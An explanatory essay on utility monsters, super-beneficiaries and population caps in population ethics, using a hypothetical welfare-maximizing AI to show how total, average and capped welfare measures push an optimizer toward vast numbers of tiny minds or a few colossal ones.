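# Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries when population size is capped

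## What are utility monsters, super-beneficiaries and population caps?

A utility monster is an imagined being that gains more welfare from any sacrifice by others than those others lose. Welfare is how well a life goes for the being living it. Since 1974 philosophers have used the monster as an objection to utilitarianism, the family of theories on which the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. A population cap is a limit on how many beings may exist, or on how many of them a decision-maker counts. Utility monsters come up in debates about how to share resources and population caps in debates about how many beings there should be, but both matter in the design of artificial intelligence. An AI system that tries to maximize everyone's welfare may favour enormous numbers of tiny minds, and if its designers respond by limiting the numbers, it may favour a few enormous minds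 instead.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system controls a fixed amount of computer hardware, and its designers have told it to produce as much welfare as it can, no matter whose. The hardware can run digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience) of any size. Bigger minds have more welfare, but less per unit of hardware, so the AI does best by running a trillion insect-scale minds. Its designers had hoped for something more like a flourishing civilization, so they tell it to count the welfare of no more than ten beings. The AI plans ten colossal minds instead, each with two thousand times the welfare of a human-sized one.

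| What the hardware runs | Welfare of each mind | Score if all count | Score if only ten count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion insect-like minds | 1 | 1 trillion | 10 |
| A million human-sized minds | 10,000 | 10 billion | 100,000 |
| Ten colossal minds | 20 million | 200 million | 200 million |

The colossal minds have the same score in both columns. When everyone is counted, they are the worst of the three options, with a five-thousandth of the insects' score. They are the best in the other column only because the other two scores fall so sharply. Human-sized minds come second in both columns.

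### Nozick's monster

The utility monster comes from a two-sentence passage by the American philosopher Robert Nozick in *Constraints and Animals*, an extract from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick imagines beings who get "enormously greater gains in utility", or welfare, from any sacrifice of other people than those people lose. Utilitarian theory then seems to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw", because each sacrifice raises total welfare. Nozick calls this unacceptable and doesn't argue the point further, since the example is meant to be enough.

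Fewer readers know that the passage comes from a discussion of animals. Nozick is examining "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", a position that lets people use or sacrifice an animal whenever the benefit to others exceeds the animal's loss, but gives human beings protections that no such benefit can override. The monster helps to show what is wrong with the first half. If people always gain far more from sacrificing an animal than the animal loses, the position makes animals "too subordinate to persons". People would then be "utility devourers" with respect to animals, so the monster had a possible real-life counterpart from the beginning.

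In the next paragraph, Nozick calls utilitarianism "notoriously inept" at handling questions about the number of people. Maximizing total happiness means adding people as long as each new person's happiness outweighs the happiness others lose because of them. Maximizing average happiness would let a person kill everyone else if doing so made the killer ecstatic enough. Nozick doesn't connect this problem to the utility monster.

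### Total and average welfare

Derek Parfit (1984) gives the standard formulation of these two measures in *Reasons and Persons*. On the total view, a population is better if it has more total welfare, and on the average view, if it has more welfare per being. Parfit takes the average over all the lives that are ever lived, not just current ones. This weakens the case of the ecstatic killer, because an early death makes the victim's life go worse and so lowers the average. But a killer who gained enough welfare, as a utility monster would, would still raise the average.

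Four beings with welfare levels of 10, 8, 6 and 4 have a total welfare of 28 and an average of 7. Adding a fifth being at level 2 raises the total to 30 but lowers the average to 6, so the addition is better on the total view and worse on the average view. If the population instead stays at four and resources shift toward the first being, so that the levels become 37, 1, 1 and 1, the total rises to 40 and the average to 10. This outcome is better than the original distribution on both views, even though three of the four beings have lost most of their welfare.

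While the number of beings is fixed, the average is the total divided by a constant, so the average and total views always rank outcomes the same way. Their rankings can differ once the number is free to change. On the average view, it would be better still if the three beings at level 1 had never existed, which would leave one being and an average of 37. On the total view, those three are worth having because they add 3 units. The views differ on whether extra beings are worth having, but neither includes any objection to concentrating welfare in one being.

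### Efficiency, capacity and status

Nozick used his monster to test a theory. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that such beings could actually come to exist, for instance as digital minds that run faster than human brains or feel more intense pleasures than we do. They consider "utility monster" a pejorative and potentially offensive label for beings who may just have unusual needs or be able to live extraordinarily good lives. They instead use "super-beneficiary", which they define as a being "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources".

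Parfit quotes an earlier writer, Mackay, who compares sentient beings to boilers. An engineer chooses the boilers that waste least, and in the same way, Mackay argues, it is just to choose the beings that convert resources into happiness most efficiently. Parfit remarks that one could call this a grotesque distortion of the part of morality that deals with human well-being.

Efficiency differs from welfare capacity, which the research organization Rethink Priorities defines as the range of how good or bad an animal's life can be. This definition leaves out the resources needed to bring the animal to any point in that range. In the opening example, the insect-like minds are very efficient but have almost no welfare capacity. The colossal minds have immense capacity but are inefficient, because ten of them produce 200 million units of welfare when human-sized minds on the same hardware would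 produce ten billion.

So the beings that a cap favours need not be utility monsters in Nozick's sense. A utility monster gains more welfare from resources than others lose by giving them up, whereas moving hardware from the insects to a colossal mind destroys more welfare than it creates. The cap favours colossal minds because it allows only ten beings and hardware is not scarce, so total welfare depends on how much welfare each being can have.

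Moral status concerns how much a given amount of a being's welfare matters. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who holds that the weight of an interest depends on the status of the being that has it, and that status depends on psychological attributes and potentials. On this view, if two beings suffer equally, the suffering of the one with higher status counts for more. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a "super-patient". Some philosophers deny that super-patients are possible, because they think human beings already have full moral status and nothing can exceed it.

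Writers have not used these distinctions consistently. The forum wiki entry *Super-beneficiaries* treats the term as a polite synonym for "utility monster", although Shulman and Bostrom say only that "super-beneficiary" may be the closest match for that ambiguous phrase. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) characterizes super-beneficiaries by their "stronger morally relevant interests", a description that omits efficiency. A being with an enormous capacity for welfare that also needed enormous amounts of hardware could fit the 2023 description without meeting the 2020 definition.

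Another slip matters more for the question of caps. The first route to super-beneficiaries that Shulman and Bostrom list is reproductive capacity. Software can be copied quickly, so digital minds could soon outnumber humans and have greater collective claims. Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that this conflates two ways of outweighing humanity. A crowd of digital minds may have more total welfare than all humans even if none of them is better than a human at turning resources into welfare. Large numbers also don't show that the crowd as a whole is more efficient than humanity as a whole. The objection seems right, though Mathers allows that the fault may only be a misplaced subsection. Discussions of caps still need to distinguish the two cases, because a limit on numbers would prevent the crowd but not a lone super-beneficiary.

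### Why an optimizer ends up at an extreme

The AI in the opening case is an idealized impartial optimizer, an agent that picks whatever option scores highest on a measure of welfare that favours no being for who or what it is. It gives more to beings with more to gain, rather than equal shares to all, and gives a super-patient nothing extra for its status. Its choices can still be extreme. The article *Edge instantiation*, from the literature on how to get AI systems to do what their designers intend, describes the tendency of a maximizer's best option to lie at a strange extreme of the available possibilities. Its main example is Bill Hibbard's suggestion of giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile, with pictures of smiling people as the training material. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an advanced system with this goal would fill all the space it could reach with molecular smiley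 faces. The system need not be malicious or misread its goal to do this. If the score rises with the number of faces, the best plan is to make each face as small as possible so that the most will fit. The article credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to drive the unconstrained features to extreme values.

The trillion insect-like minds repeat the problem with the smiley faces. When many small minds yield more welfare than a few large ones, the optimizer shrinks each mind until shrinking it further would no longer raise total welfare. If the number of minds is fixed, the optimizer can raise the total only by increasing the welfare of each mind, so it makes them as large as possible. In either case, it has no reason to stop at minds like ours.

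### Numbers in place of intensity

Parfit connected utility monsters to population size. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit considers a world where several billion people live on starvation rations so that everything else can go to Nozick's monster. To justify this, the monster's life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as the life of anyone we know, and Parfit doubts that we can imagine this even dimly. But we can easily imagine a vast population, which Parfit calls Z, whose members all have lives barely worth living. Parfit calls Z "another Utility Monster" because it too can outweigh a smaller number of people with excellent lives, though through the number of lives it contains rather than the quality of a single life. Two years later, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) describes the people in Z as having nothing but muzak and potatoes, and compares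 them to a vast heap of milk bottles with one drop in each, which may together hold more milk than any row of full bottles.

Parfit did not think anyone could produce Z in practice. Each human life takes a lot of resources before it becomes worth living, so a world of people just above that level would waste most of its resources on getting them there. It is not known whether tiny digital minds would also need so much to reach that level. If they needed little, the obstacle would largely disappear.

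If a larger population can make up for less intense wellbeing, the reverse is presumably also true. Someone who wants the most milk but may keep only ten bottles will look for very large bottles. Shulman and Bostrom extend Parfit's point, arguing that population size is only one of several dimensions along which digital minds might far exceed humans in the benefit they get from resources. A population cap limits only that dimension.

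### Does a cap create the pull?

Whether a population cap causes an optimizer to build giant minds depends on how welfare varies with the size of a mind, which Shulman and Bostrom consider. If welfare grows faster than the resources needed to build the mind (increasing returns), the greatest total comes from putting all the resources into a few giant minds, and an optimizer on the total view will do this even without a cap. If it would build only three minds anyway, a limit of ten changes nothing, and the cap is said not to bind. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed (diminishing returns), the greatest total comes from huge numbers of tiny minds, and the optimizer will build giants only if a cap rules out those numbers. Shulman and Bostrom think human-sized minds would be best only by a rather suspicious coincidence, some threshold or kink in the curve at exactly our size.

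Under diminishing returns, then, the cap changes the outcome. It might create the incentive to build extreme beings, or it might only remove a competing incentive. In the opening case, a colossal mind was worth 20 million units both before and after the designers intervened, which suggests that the optimizer always had a reason to build such minds but at first had a much stronger reason to build something else. The average view also suggests that the cap isn't the source of the incentive, since an optimizer that maximizes average welfare gains nothing from numbers as such and may create a few extreme beings even without a cap. The distinction matters to designers because a better-drawn cap might avoid an incentive that the cap itself creates, but redrawing it won't remove one that comes from the measure of welfare.

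## Why limit how much numbers count, and how can it be done?

The best-known reason for limiting how much numbers count is the Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit's name for an implication of the total view. For any ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger population, such as Z, would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. If each of the ten billion has a welfare level of 100, their total is a trillion, and slightly more than a trillion people at level 1 have a greater total. Lowering the larger population's welfare level to 0.01 doesn't avoid the conclusion, since a hundred times as many people would have the same total.

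Parfit expected most people to find this hard to accept, and he did not think the practical obstacles to producing Z defended the total view. Similarly, someone who cares only about preventing suffering has to regard the painless destruction of all life as the best outcome, and saying that nobody can bring it about would be a poor defence of that view.

Shulman and Bostrom give more immediate reasons to worry about numbers. Under diminishing returns, insects may already have far more total capacity for welfare than humanity, and enough of the simplest digital minds would take precedence over both. Nobody knows how simple a mind can be and still have welfare, but Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories of consciousness, when specific enough to apply to computers, seem to imply that extremely minimal systems are conscious.

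Copying also strains institutions, so people who reject the total view have reason to worry about it too. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income and digital minds qualify. As these minds multiplied, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive, toward the much smaller amount that keeps a digital mind running. If the money went wherever it did most good, it would go mainly to digital minds, because a sum that buys a human one more day of life might buy a digital mind a year. And if every mind had a vote, minds that copied themselves fast enough would soon have a majority and could control the payments and property rights.

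### How many digital minds might there be?

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, makes two separate estimates for the coming decades. Shiller counts AI systems that show enough of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, an ability to act in open-ended environments, an ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. Neither figure is an estimate of how many systems will be conscious.

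The first method is based on demand. It estimates how many customers would adopt such systems for each possible use, including as virtual friends, secretaries, game characters, employees and robots. The second is based on supply. It projects the total computing power of AI chips, assumes that a small share of it runs digital minds, and calculates how many minds that share could support. The assumed share is 0.01% in the moderate scenario and 0.1% in the optimistic one, which also assumes faster growth in computing power.

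| Year | Demand, median | Demand, 97.5th percentile | Supply, moderate | Supply, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million | 14 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 43 billion | 1.7 billion | 113 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 63 billion | 2.2 billion | 249 billion |

The median estimate for 2045 is roughly one digital mind for every nine or ten people alive today. Near the top of the range, digital minds outnumber humans by 2035. These figures are speculative, and Shiller expects the true range of uncertainty to span several orders of magnitude.

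The number of digital minds stays low mostly because demand is limited. Shiller assumes that companies will build digital minds to serve human needs and will stop once those needs are met, with plenty of computing power left over. An AI system that maximized welfare would have no such reason to stop. If all the computing power in the moderate scenario for 2045 went to digital minds, instead of 0.01%, the same calculation would give about 22 trillion of them.

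The estimates also depend on what counts as one mind. Shiller counts the roles that users see, so a single model running on one cluster of chips might count as a hundred minds if it acted as a virtual friend to a hundred people. Someone who counted models would count it as one. Any population cap faces the same difficulty, since a limit of ten billion beings means little without a way to tell one being from two. Shiller also tries weighting each kind of system by how strongly it shows the five traits and how many hours a year it runs. Simulated characters, among the most numerous kinds, then matter much less, and virtual friends and robot pets make up most of the median total.

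### Limits on how many beings exist

The most direct remedy is a hard cap on how many beings may exist. It keeps the same measure of welfare but rules out populations above the cap. The rule is to maximize u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ subject to n ≤ N, where u₁, u₂ and so on are the welfare levels of the beings who exist, n is their number, and N is the cap. With N = 4, four beings at levels 10, 8, 6 and 4 still have a value of 28, but the rule forbids adding a fifth at level 2.

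Shulman and Bostrom discuss reproductive quotas of this kind for digital minds. To test whether such quotas would be fair, they ask what humans would accept in similar circumstances. If people could feed garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, societies would surely restrict how often they did it, because otherwise a few prolific parents could bankrupt the welfare system. A society could issue a fixed number of permits, which would be a hard cap, or it could make prospective parents post a bond large enough to cover their children's needs. The bond would protect the welfare system but wouldn't cap the population, since a rich enough parent could keep having children indefinitely. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such rules would be acceptable for humans with this ability, they may also be acceptable for digital minds that have it. They concede that the same restrictions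 would infringe the reproductive liberty of humans as we are now.

A quota also has to specify whether it limits the beings alive at one time or all those who ever live. Human generations turn over slowly, but an operator can delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with a fully developed copy of the latest edition. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could make this very common. If a quota allowed ten minds at a time and each was replaced daily, about 365,000 would live in a century. Population ethicists usually count everyone who ever lives, so a cap of ten at a time could still permit an enormous population.

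A cap on how many people can exist blocks the Repugnant Conclusion in its general form. Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, points out that the usual proof assumes, though nobody had formally noticed it, that for any possible population there is a larger one with the same level of welfare. If there were a largest possible population, and its members could all have very high welfare, no population with barely good lives could be better than it. Arrhenius doesn't think nature sets such a maximum, but a law or an AI system's instructions could. However, a cap rules out only populations that exceed it. With a cap of a trillion, a trillion people at level 1 still have twice the total welfare of five billion people at level 100.

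### Limits on how many beings count

A cap on counting lets any number of beings exist but limits how much they add to the score. In one version, only the best-off N beings count. With N = 4, adding the fifth being at level 2 leaves the score at 28. This version can leave any amount of suffering out of the score. A population with four beings at level 10 and a million in agony scores 40, the same as it would without the million.

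In another version everyone counts, but each being's weight shrinks once the population exceeds the cap. If five beings share the weight of four, each has a weight of four-fifths, and their total of 30 becomes a score of 24. In general each of n beings has a weight of N/n when n is greater than N, which gives the formula

value = min(n, N) × average welfare,

where min(n, N) is whichever of the two numbers is smaller. Below the cap this is the total view, and above it the ranking is the same as on the average view. The fifth being's life is worth living, but its existence lowers the score from 28 to 24 because it brings down the average.

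A fixed class weight gives a class of beings the same total weight W however many members it has, so the value of the class is W × average welfare. Within the class, this amounts to the average view. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something similar for elections, in which people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. A person with 99 copies would have a hundredth of a vote, and so would each copy. The table shows how a fixed class weight differs from a cap on counting when the class has few members.

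| Rule | Two beings (10, 8) | Four beings (10, 8, 6, 4) | Five beings (10, 8, 6, 4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Average view | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| At most four may exist | 18 | 28 | forbidden |
| Only the best-off four count | 18 | 28 | 28 |
| Weights shrink above four | 18 | 28 | 24 |
| Fixed class weight of four | 36 | 28 | 24 |

If a class has a fixed weight of four and only two members, each member counts double, so the smallest of the three populations is the best. Arrhenius describes an extreme case of this, the Reversed Repugnant Conclusion. On the average view, one person at welfare level 101 is better than ten billion people at level 100, and the same holds within any class that has a fixed weight. The way classes are divided also matters. If someone persuades the authorities to split digital minds into two classes and give each the full weight, digital minds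 as a whole count twice as much.

### Soft caps

A hard cap distinguishes abruptly between the Nth being and the next. In *Value and population size* (1983), Hurka proposed a smoother alternative in response to the Repugnant Conclusion. He starts from the thought that adding people is more valuable when there are few than when there are many. For example, Greaves writes in *Population axiology* that it seems more worthwhile to add a happy person to a world where only ten people will ever live than to one with 100 billion.

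The usual formula is

value = f(n) × average welfare,

where f(n) rises with the number of beings but levels off toward a maximum. For a simple, very steep example, let each being add half as much to f as the one before. Then f(1) is 1, f(2) is 1.5, f(3) is 1.75, and f never quite reaches 2. No population at level 1, however large, can score as much as 2, so a single being at level 3 is better than all of them. A more realistic curve would level off only after billions of people, but the reasoning would be the same. The score of a crowd with barely good lives can't exceed the maximum of f multiplied by their tiny level of welfare, and a large enough population of very happy people will beat that.

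Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, explain that Hurka's formula applied only to populations in which everyone has equal welfare. In 1986 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng extended it to unequal populations by using average welfare. Several of the other rules are special cases of Ng's version. If f(n) = n it is the total view, and if f is constant it is the average view, or a fixed class weight when that constant is W. The shrinking weights of the previous section correspond to f(n) = min(n, N). The Repugnant Conclusion follows if and only if f can grow without limit, so the total view is the only one of these rules that implies it.

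But these rules imply what Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people whose lives are worse than nothing than to add people whose lives are worth living. Suppose 100 beings each have a welfare level of 10, for a score of 1,000, and each being's weight shrinks as the population grows past 100. Adding one being at level −10 reduces the score to about 980. Adding 100 beings at level 1 reduces it to 550, because they lower the average much further. Bossert and colleagues prove that, in a much wider family of rules, any rule that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion, provided that inequalities among a few beings cease to matter as the rest of the population grows.

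Sider found a soft cap that escapes because it doesn't meet this last condition. Earlier critics had argued that compromises between the total and average views must, like the average view, sometimes count merely adding people with good lives as a change for the worse. *Might theory X be a theory of diminishing marginal value?* (Sider 1991) shows that some compromises don't. Sider's formula ranks beings with positive welfare from best off to worst off. The best-off being counts in full, and each later being's weight is the previous weight divided by a constant r. Beings with negative welfare have a separate list that starts with the worst off. With r = 2, the four beings at levels 10, 8, 6 and 4 score 10 + 4 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 16. Adding a fifth at level 2 raises the score by an eighth of a unit, so it is a small improvement.

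Sider's formula favours inequality. In an example from Greaves, Jim has a welfare level of 100 and Bob has 20. With r = 2, the formula gives them a score of 110. If Jim gave Bob 40 units, so that both were at 60, the score would fall to 90. Raising both to 65 would increase their total welfare to 130, ten units more than at the start, but the score would be only 97.5. Greaves finds this unacceptable, and so did Sider, who offered the formula only as a counterexample to the earlier critics.

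Asheim and Zuber (2014) studied rules that reverse the order and give the greatest weight to whoever is worst off. With the same halving weights, Jim and Bob score 70 before the transfer and 90 after it. The next table compares the three soft caps using the same populations as before.

| Soft cap | Two beings (10, 8) | Four beings (10, 8, 6, 4) | Five beings (10, 8, 6, 4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(n) × average | 13.5 | 13.1 | 11.6 |
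| Most weight to the best off | 14 | 16 | 16.1 |
| Most weight to the worst off | 13 | 10.3 | 7.1 |

All three formulas give the same score when everyone has the same welfare, so they limit numbers equally strictly. They differ only in whose welfare gets the most weight when welfare is unequal. A designer who chooses a soft cap still has to decide whether to give more weight to the best-off or the worst-off. This choice matters a great deal if one being might have far more welfare than the others.

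Using a soft cap also means choosing how quickly the curve levels off. In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, Spears and Stefánsson (2021) start from the modest requirement that adding someone with an excellent life by today's standards, such as a professor in a rich country, shouldn't make the world worse. They then assume that humanity has a long and prosperous future, so that average welfare over all of history, including the future, is higher than it has been so far. If that future is good enough, the professor would be below average, and adding them would bring the average down. To make up for this, f must still be rising quite fast at a population of many billions, so it can barely have begun to level off. They conclude that two leading soft caps, once adjusted in this way, come very close to the total view.

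Such views still reject the Repugnant Conclusion as a general claim, because f eventually levels off. But they imply countless instances of it, in which a particular larger population with barely good lives is better than a particular population of very happy people. A soft cap that levels off early enough to prevent this implies that adding some excellent lives makes the world worse.

### Suffering and the Absurd Conclusion

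Anyone who proposes such a limit must decide how to treat lives that are worse than nothing. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit considered limiting the value of good lives while leaving the badness of suffering unlimited. On this Limited Quantity View, extra people with good lives add value only up to some maximum in any one period, although later generations can add more. According to Beard and Kaczmarek's *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, Parfit seems at one point to have found such a view attractive. One reason not to discount suffering is that a life of unbearable pain seems just as bad whether a million other people exist or a trillion.

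Parfit rejected the combination because it leads to what he called the Absurd Conclusion. Suppose the value of each century is min(G, L) − S, where G is the total welfare of the good lives in it, L is the limit, and S is the total suffering of the bad lives. Suppose also that each good life is worth 1, each bad life is worth −10, and L is ten billion. In one possible future, ten billion people live in each of ten billion centuries, and all but one person in each century have good lives. Each century is worth almost ten billion, so this future is extremely good. In another possible future, the same good and bad lives are all lived in a single century. The good lives now count for only ten billion in total, while the ten billion bad lives count for −100 billion. This future is very bad, although it differs from the first only in when people live.

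Beard and Kaczmarek argue that it is just as absurd to apply a single limit to everyone who ever lives, which avoids treating time as special. With the same numbers, a planet of ten billion people, one of whom has a bad life, is worth almost ten billion. A billion such planets are together worth nothing, because their bad lives exactly cancel the limited value of the good ones. Adding more planets makes the universe as a whole bad, even though life on them is no worse than life on the first.

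Parfit's solution, in a late paper, was to remove the limit on the combined value of lives worth living. He held that the existence of anyone with such a life is good in itself. Removing the limit avoids the absurdity but makes the Repugnant Conclusion harder to resist. Beard and Kaczmarek explain that, to resist it, Parfit had to deny that enough slightly good lives must together be worth more than a fixed number of much better ones.

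In *What's really wrong with the Limited Quantity View* (2001), the philosopher Tim Mulgan argues that Parfit's case against the view fails, but that a new and more general objection defeats it along with a broad range of other utilitarian views. If he is right, a designer could answer Parfit and still not have a defensible cap.

The alternative is to limit good and bad alike, as the formula f(n) × average does. Multiplying a population without changing its mix of lives leaves the average the same, so a good world can't turn bad just by growing. But the formula also limits how much suffering can count. Suppose each being's weight shrinks once there are more than a million beings, so that f(n) stays at one million. If every being has a welfare level of −10, the score is −10 million whether there are a million beings or a trillion.

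## What does a welfare maximizer do once numbers are limited?

An optimizer with limited resources has to decide how many beings to create and how much to spend on each. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*, study the simplest version, in which there is one resource and everyone alive gets an equal share. Let R be the amount of the resource and w(r) the welfare of a being that gets r units of it. If n beings share everything, each gets r = R/n, and their total welfare is

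n × w(R/n) = R × w(r)/r.

Since R is fixed, an optimizer on the total view only has to find the size of mind that gives the most welfare per unit of resource, w(r)/r.

Suppose that at most N beings may exist, and that N minds of the most efficient size would use only part of the resource. The optimizer can't use the rest to make more minds, so it makes bigger ones. It looks for the design that yields the most welfare when each being can have R/N units. In the table below, R is 1,000,000 and the optimizer can choose from three designs.

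| Design | Cost of each | Welfare of each | Total with no cap | Total with a cap of 10,000 | Total with a cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Middling | 100 | 50 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Giant | 10,000 | 2,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Without a cap, the optimizer builds a million small minds. With a cap of 10,000, it builds only middling minds, because 10,000 small ones would leave 99% of the resource unused. With a cap of 100, it builds only giants. As the cap tightens, the highest possible total welfare falls from 1,000,000 to 500,000 to 200,000, while each being's welfare rises from 1 to 50 to 2,000.

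These caps happen to fit the designs exactly, but a cap of 1,000 does not. It leaves 1,000 units for each place, which is too many for a middling mind and too few for a giant. The best plan is then 91 giants and 900 middling minds, with a total welfare of 227,000. A cap can therefore also produce a very unequal population. With a cap of ten, ten giants would use only a tenth of the resource, and the optimizer could raise its score only by finding a larger design.

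### Diminishing and increasing returns

If minds can be of any size, a curve relating welfare to resources can replace the three designs. Let w(r) = rᵃ, with a between 0 and 1 so that returns diminish, and suppose no mind can run on less than one unit. When n minds share R units equally, total welfare is Rᵃ × n¹⁻ᵃ, which rises with n, so the optimizer creates as many minds as the cap allows. For example, suppose a is ½, so that welfare is the square root of resources, R is 1,000,000 and the cap is 100. Each of the hundred beings gets 10,000 units and has a welfare level of 100, for a total of 10,000. A single being with all the resources would have a welfare level of 1,000, which is ten times that of each of the hundred beings but only a tenth of their total.

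Under diminishing returns, a hard cap reduces the population to N, not to one. The optimizer also has no reason to favor any one of the N. If they all have the same design, moving resources from a larger mind to a smaller one raises total welfare.

A cap lowers total welfare more when returns diminish faster. When a is ½, halving the cap raises each being's welfare by 41% and lowers the total by 29%. When a is 0.9, halving the cap raises each being's welfare by 87% and lowers the total by only 7%. If returns are constant, the total is the same however the optimizer divides the resource, so even a very strict cap doesn't lower it.

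Under increasing returns, a welfare maximizer creates a single mind and gives it all the resources, whether or not population is capped. If a mind with r units of resources has welfare w(r) = r¹·⁵, one mind with all million units has a welfare of a billion, while ten minds sharing them equally have a total of about 316 million.

A small population can also be best if each mind starts with a welfare deficit. Suppose w(r) = √r − 5, so that a mind with fewer than 25 units has a life worse than nothing. Welfare per unit is then highest when each mind gets 100 units, and an uncapped optimizer builds 10,000 minds at level 5. If the starting deficit is 50, welfare per unit is highest at 10,000 units per mind, and the optimizer builds 100 minds at level 50. A cap of 1,000 minds would restrict the optimizer in the first case but not the second. Economists disagree about which case human societies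 resemble. Dasgupta's models support Parfit's fear that utilitarianism favours large, poor populations, but Cordoba's *Utilitarianism versus the Repugnant Conclusion* shows that other plausible assumptions can make a small, wealthy society best.

### The price of a place

A binding cap makes places in the population scarce, as well as resources. Suppose the optimizer could replace one of the hundred beings at level 100 in the earlier example with a being that needs no resources. The other 99 could then share the whole million units, for a total welfare of about 9,950. The newcomer would need a welfare level of about 50 to bring the total back to 10,000. The optimizer would therefore leave out a being at level 40, even though its life would be worth living and it would use no resources.

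This resembles critical-level utilitarianism, which Blackorby and colleagues recommend as a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The view subtracts a fixed amount c, the critical level, from each being's welfare before adding up the results, so a being below that level lowers the total. With the square-root curve and a critical level of 50, the best population is again 100 beings at level 100.

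The two rules give different results once there are more resources. If the resource grows a hundredfold, the critical-level optimizer creates 10,000 beings at level 100, whereas the capped optimizer keeps its 100 beings and raises them to level 1,000. Blackorby and colleagues call it homogeneity when the best number of beings grows in proportion to the resource. They consider this reasonable because the resource represents the carrying capacity of the environment. They also prove that, under some technical conditions, only rules in the critical-level family, which includes the total view, satisfy homogeneity. A binding hard cap violates it because every additional unit goes to beings who already exist.

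### The best number under a soft cap

A simple soft cap doesn't avoid this for the same family of curves. There is always some value in adding another being, but the best number of beings still doesn't depend on how much of the resource there is.

Let the value of a population be f(n) × average welfare, with f(n) = n/(n + M). This f levels off toward 1 and reaches half of that when there are M beings. With w(r) = rᵃ, the value is

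Rᵃ × n¹⁻ᵃ/(n + M).

R only multiplies the whole expression, so it can't affect which n is best. To find that n, consider increasing the population by 1%. This raises n¹⁻ᵃ by about (1 − a)%, and it raises the denominator by n/(n + M) of 1%. At the best n these effects cancel out, so 1 − a = n/(n + M), which gives

n = M(1 − a)/a.

Suppose M is 10 billion. The best number is 10 billion if a is ½, about 1.1 billion if a is 0.9, and about 100 million if a is 0.99. A value of 0.99 for a could be realistic for some ways of enlarging a mind. Shulman and Bostrom expect the gains from running a digital mind faster to be close to linear until speeds approach the limits of the technology. If a is ½ and the resource becomes a million times larger, the optimizer keeps the population at 10 billion and gives each being a thousand times as much welfare.

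The result is exact only for curves of this form. In general, the best number is the one at which a 1% increase in population raises f by the same percentage as a 1% increase in a being's resources raises its welfare. If welfare rises with the logarithm of resources, the best number grows slowly as resources increase. It rises from about 13 times M to about 27 times M when resources per being go from a million units to a trillion, which requires the total resource to become about two million times larger.

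Some rules give each additional being less weight but put no upper limit on the total weight. One example is nᵏ × average welfare, with k between 0 and 1. If w(r) = rᵃ, the value is Rᵃ × nᵏ⁻ᵃ, so the optimizer creates as many beings as it can when k is greater than a, and only one when k is smaller. Spears and Stefánsson calibrate this rule using their requirement that adding a well-off professor shouldn't make the world worse. If two trillion people will ever live and their average welfare is three times the professor's, k must be at least 0.67. If the average is five times the professor's, k must be at least 0.8. With k at 0.8, the optimizer would create as many beings as it can if a is ½, but only one if a is 0.9.

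If n/(n + M) has to meet the same requirement, M must be at least four trillion when the average is three times the professor's welfare, and eight trillion when it is five times. At least when a is ½, a soft cap mild enough that adding the professor counts as an improvement would therefore let the optimizer create trillions of beings before it put all further resources into making them larger.

### One being on the average view

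On the average view, a population of n equal beings has a value of w(R/n), which is highest when n is one. Blackorby and colleagues note that this holds for any amount of resource. A fixed class weight leads to the same choice within the class. If only the three designs in the table are available, one giant and a hundred giants tie, since the average is 2,000 either way. But if minds can be any size, the optimizer always gains by merging two minds' resources into one. With the square-root curve, it ends up with a single being at level 1,000, although the same resource could have supported a million small minds with a total welfare of a million.

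Crooked Timber's *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023) objects that this supposedly better population of one can't exist, because humans are social animals and castaways don't live well. That seems right for humans, but the model leaves it out by making welfare depend only on resources. To include it, suppose that a life is worthless in a community of c or fewer beings, and that in a larger community of n beings, the welfare its resources would give is multiplied by 1 − c/n. With the square-root curve, the best number on the average view is then 3c. If c is 1,000, the optimizer creates 3,000 people.

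A welfare maximizer would add beings for company only until they have as much as they need, and digital minds might need very little. Shulman and Bostrom think that virtual reality could easily provide close analogues of love and social connection. The maximizer might also design minds that do not get lonely.

Crooked Timber also objects that the point is to help families and political communities make choices, starting from the people who already exist, rather than to compare populations in the abstract. An AI system would also start with a population it had not chosen. On the average view, this starting point can completely change the answer, as the case of past populations below shows.

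### Why the measures agree at a fixed number

Once the number of beings is fixed, the total view, the average view and the various caps all imply that better-off beings are better, though they differ on how many beings there should be. Suppose two populations each have N members, ranked from worst off to best off. If every member of one population is better off than the member at the same rank in the other, the first population is better on any measure that meets two conditions. The measure must be anonymous, which Spears and Stefánsson explain as meaning that only the number of people at each welfare level matters, not who they are. Its score must also rise whenever one being's welfare rises and everyone else's stays the same.

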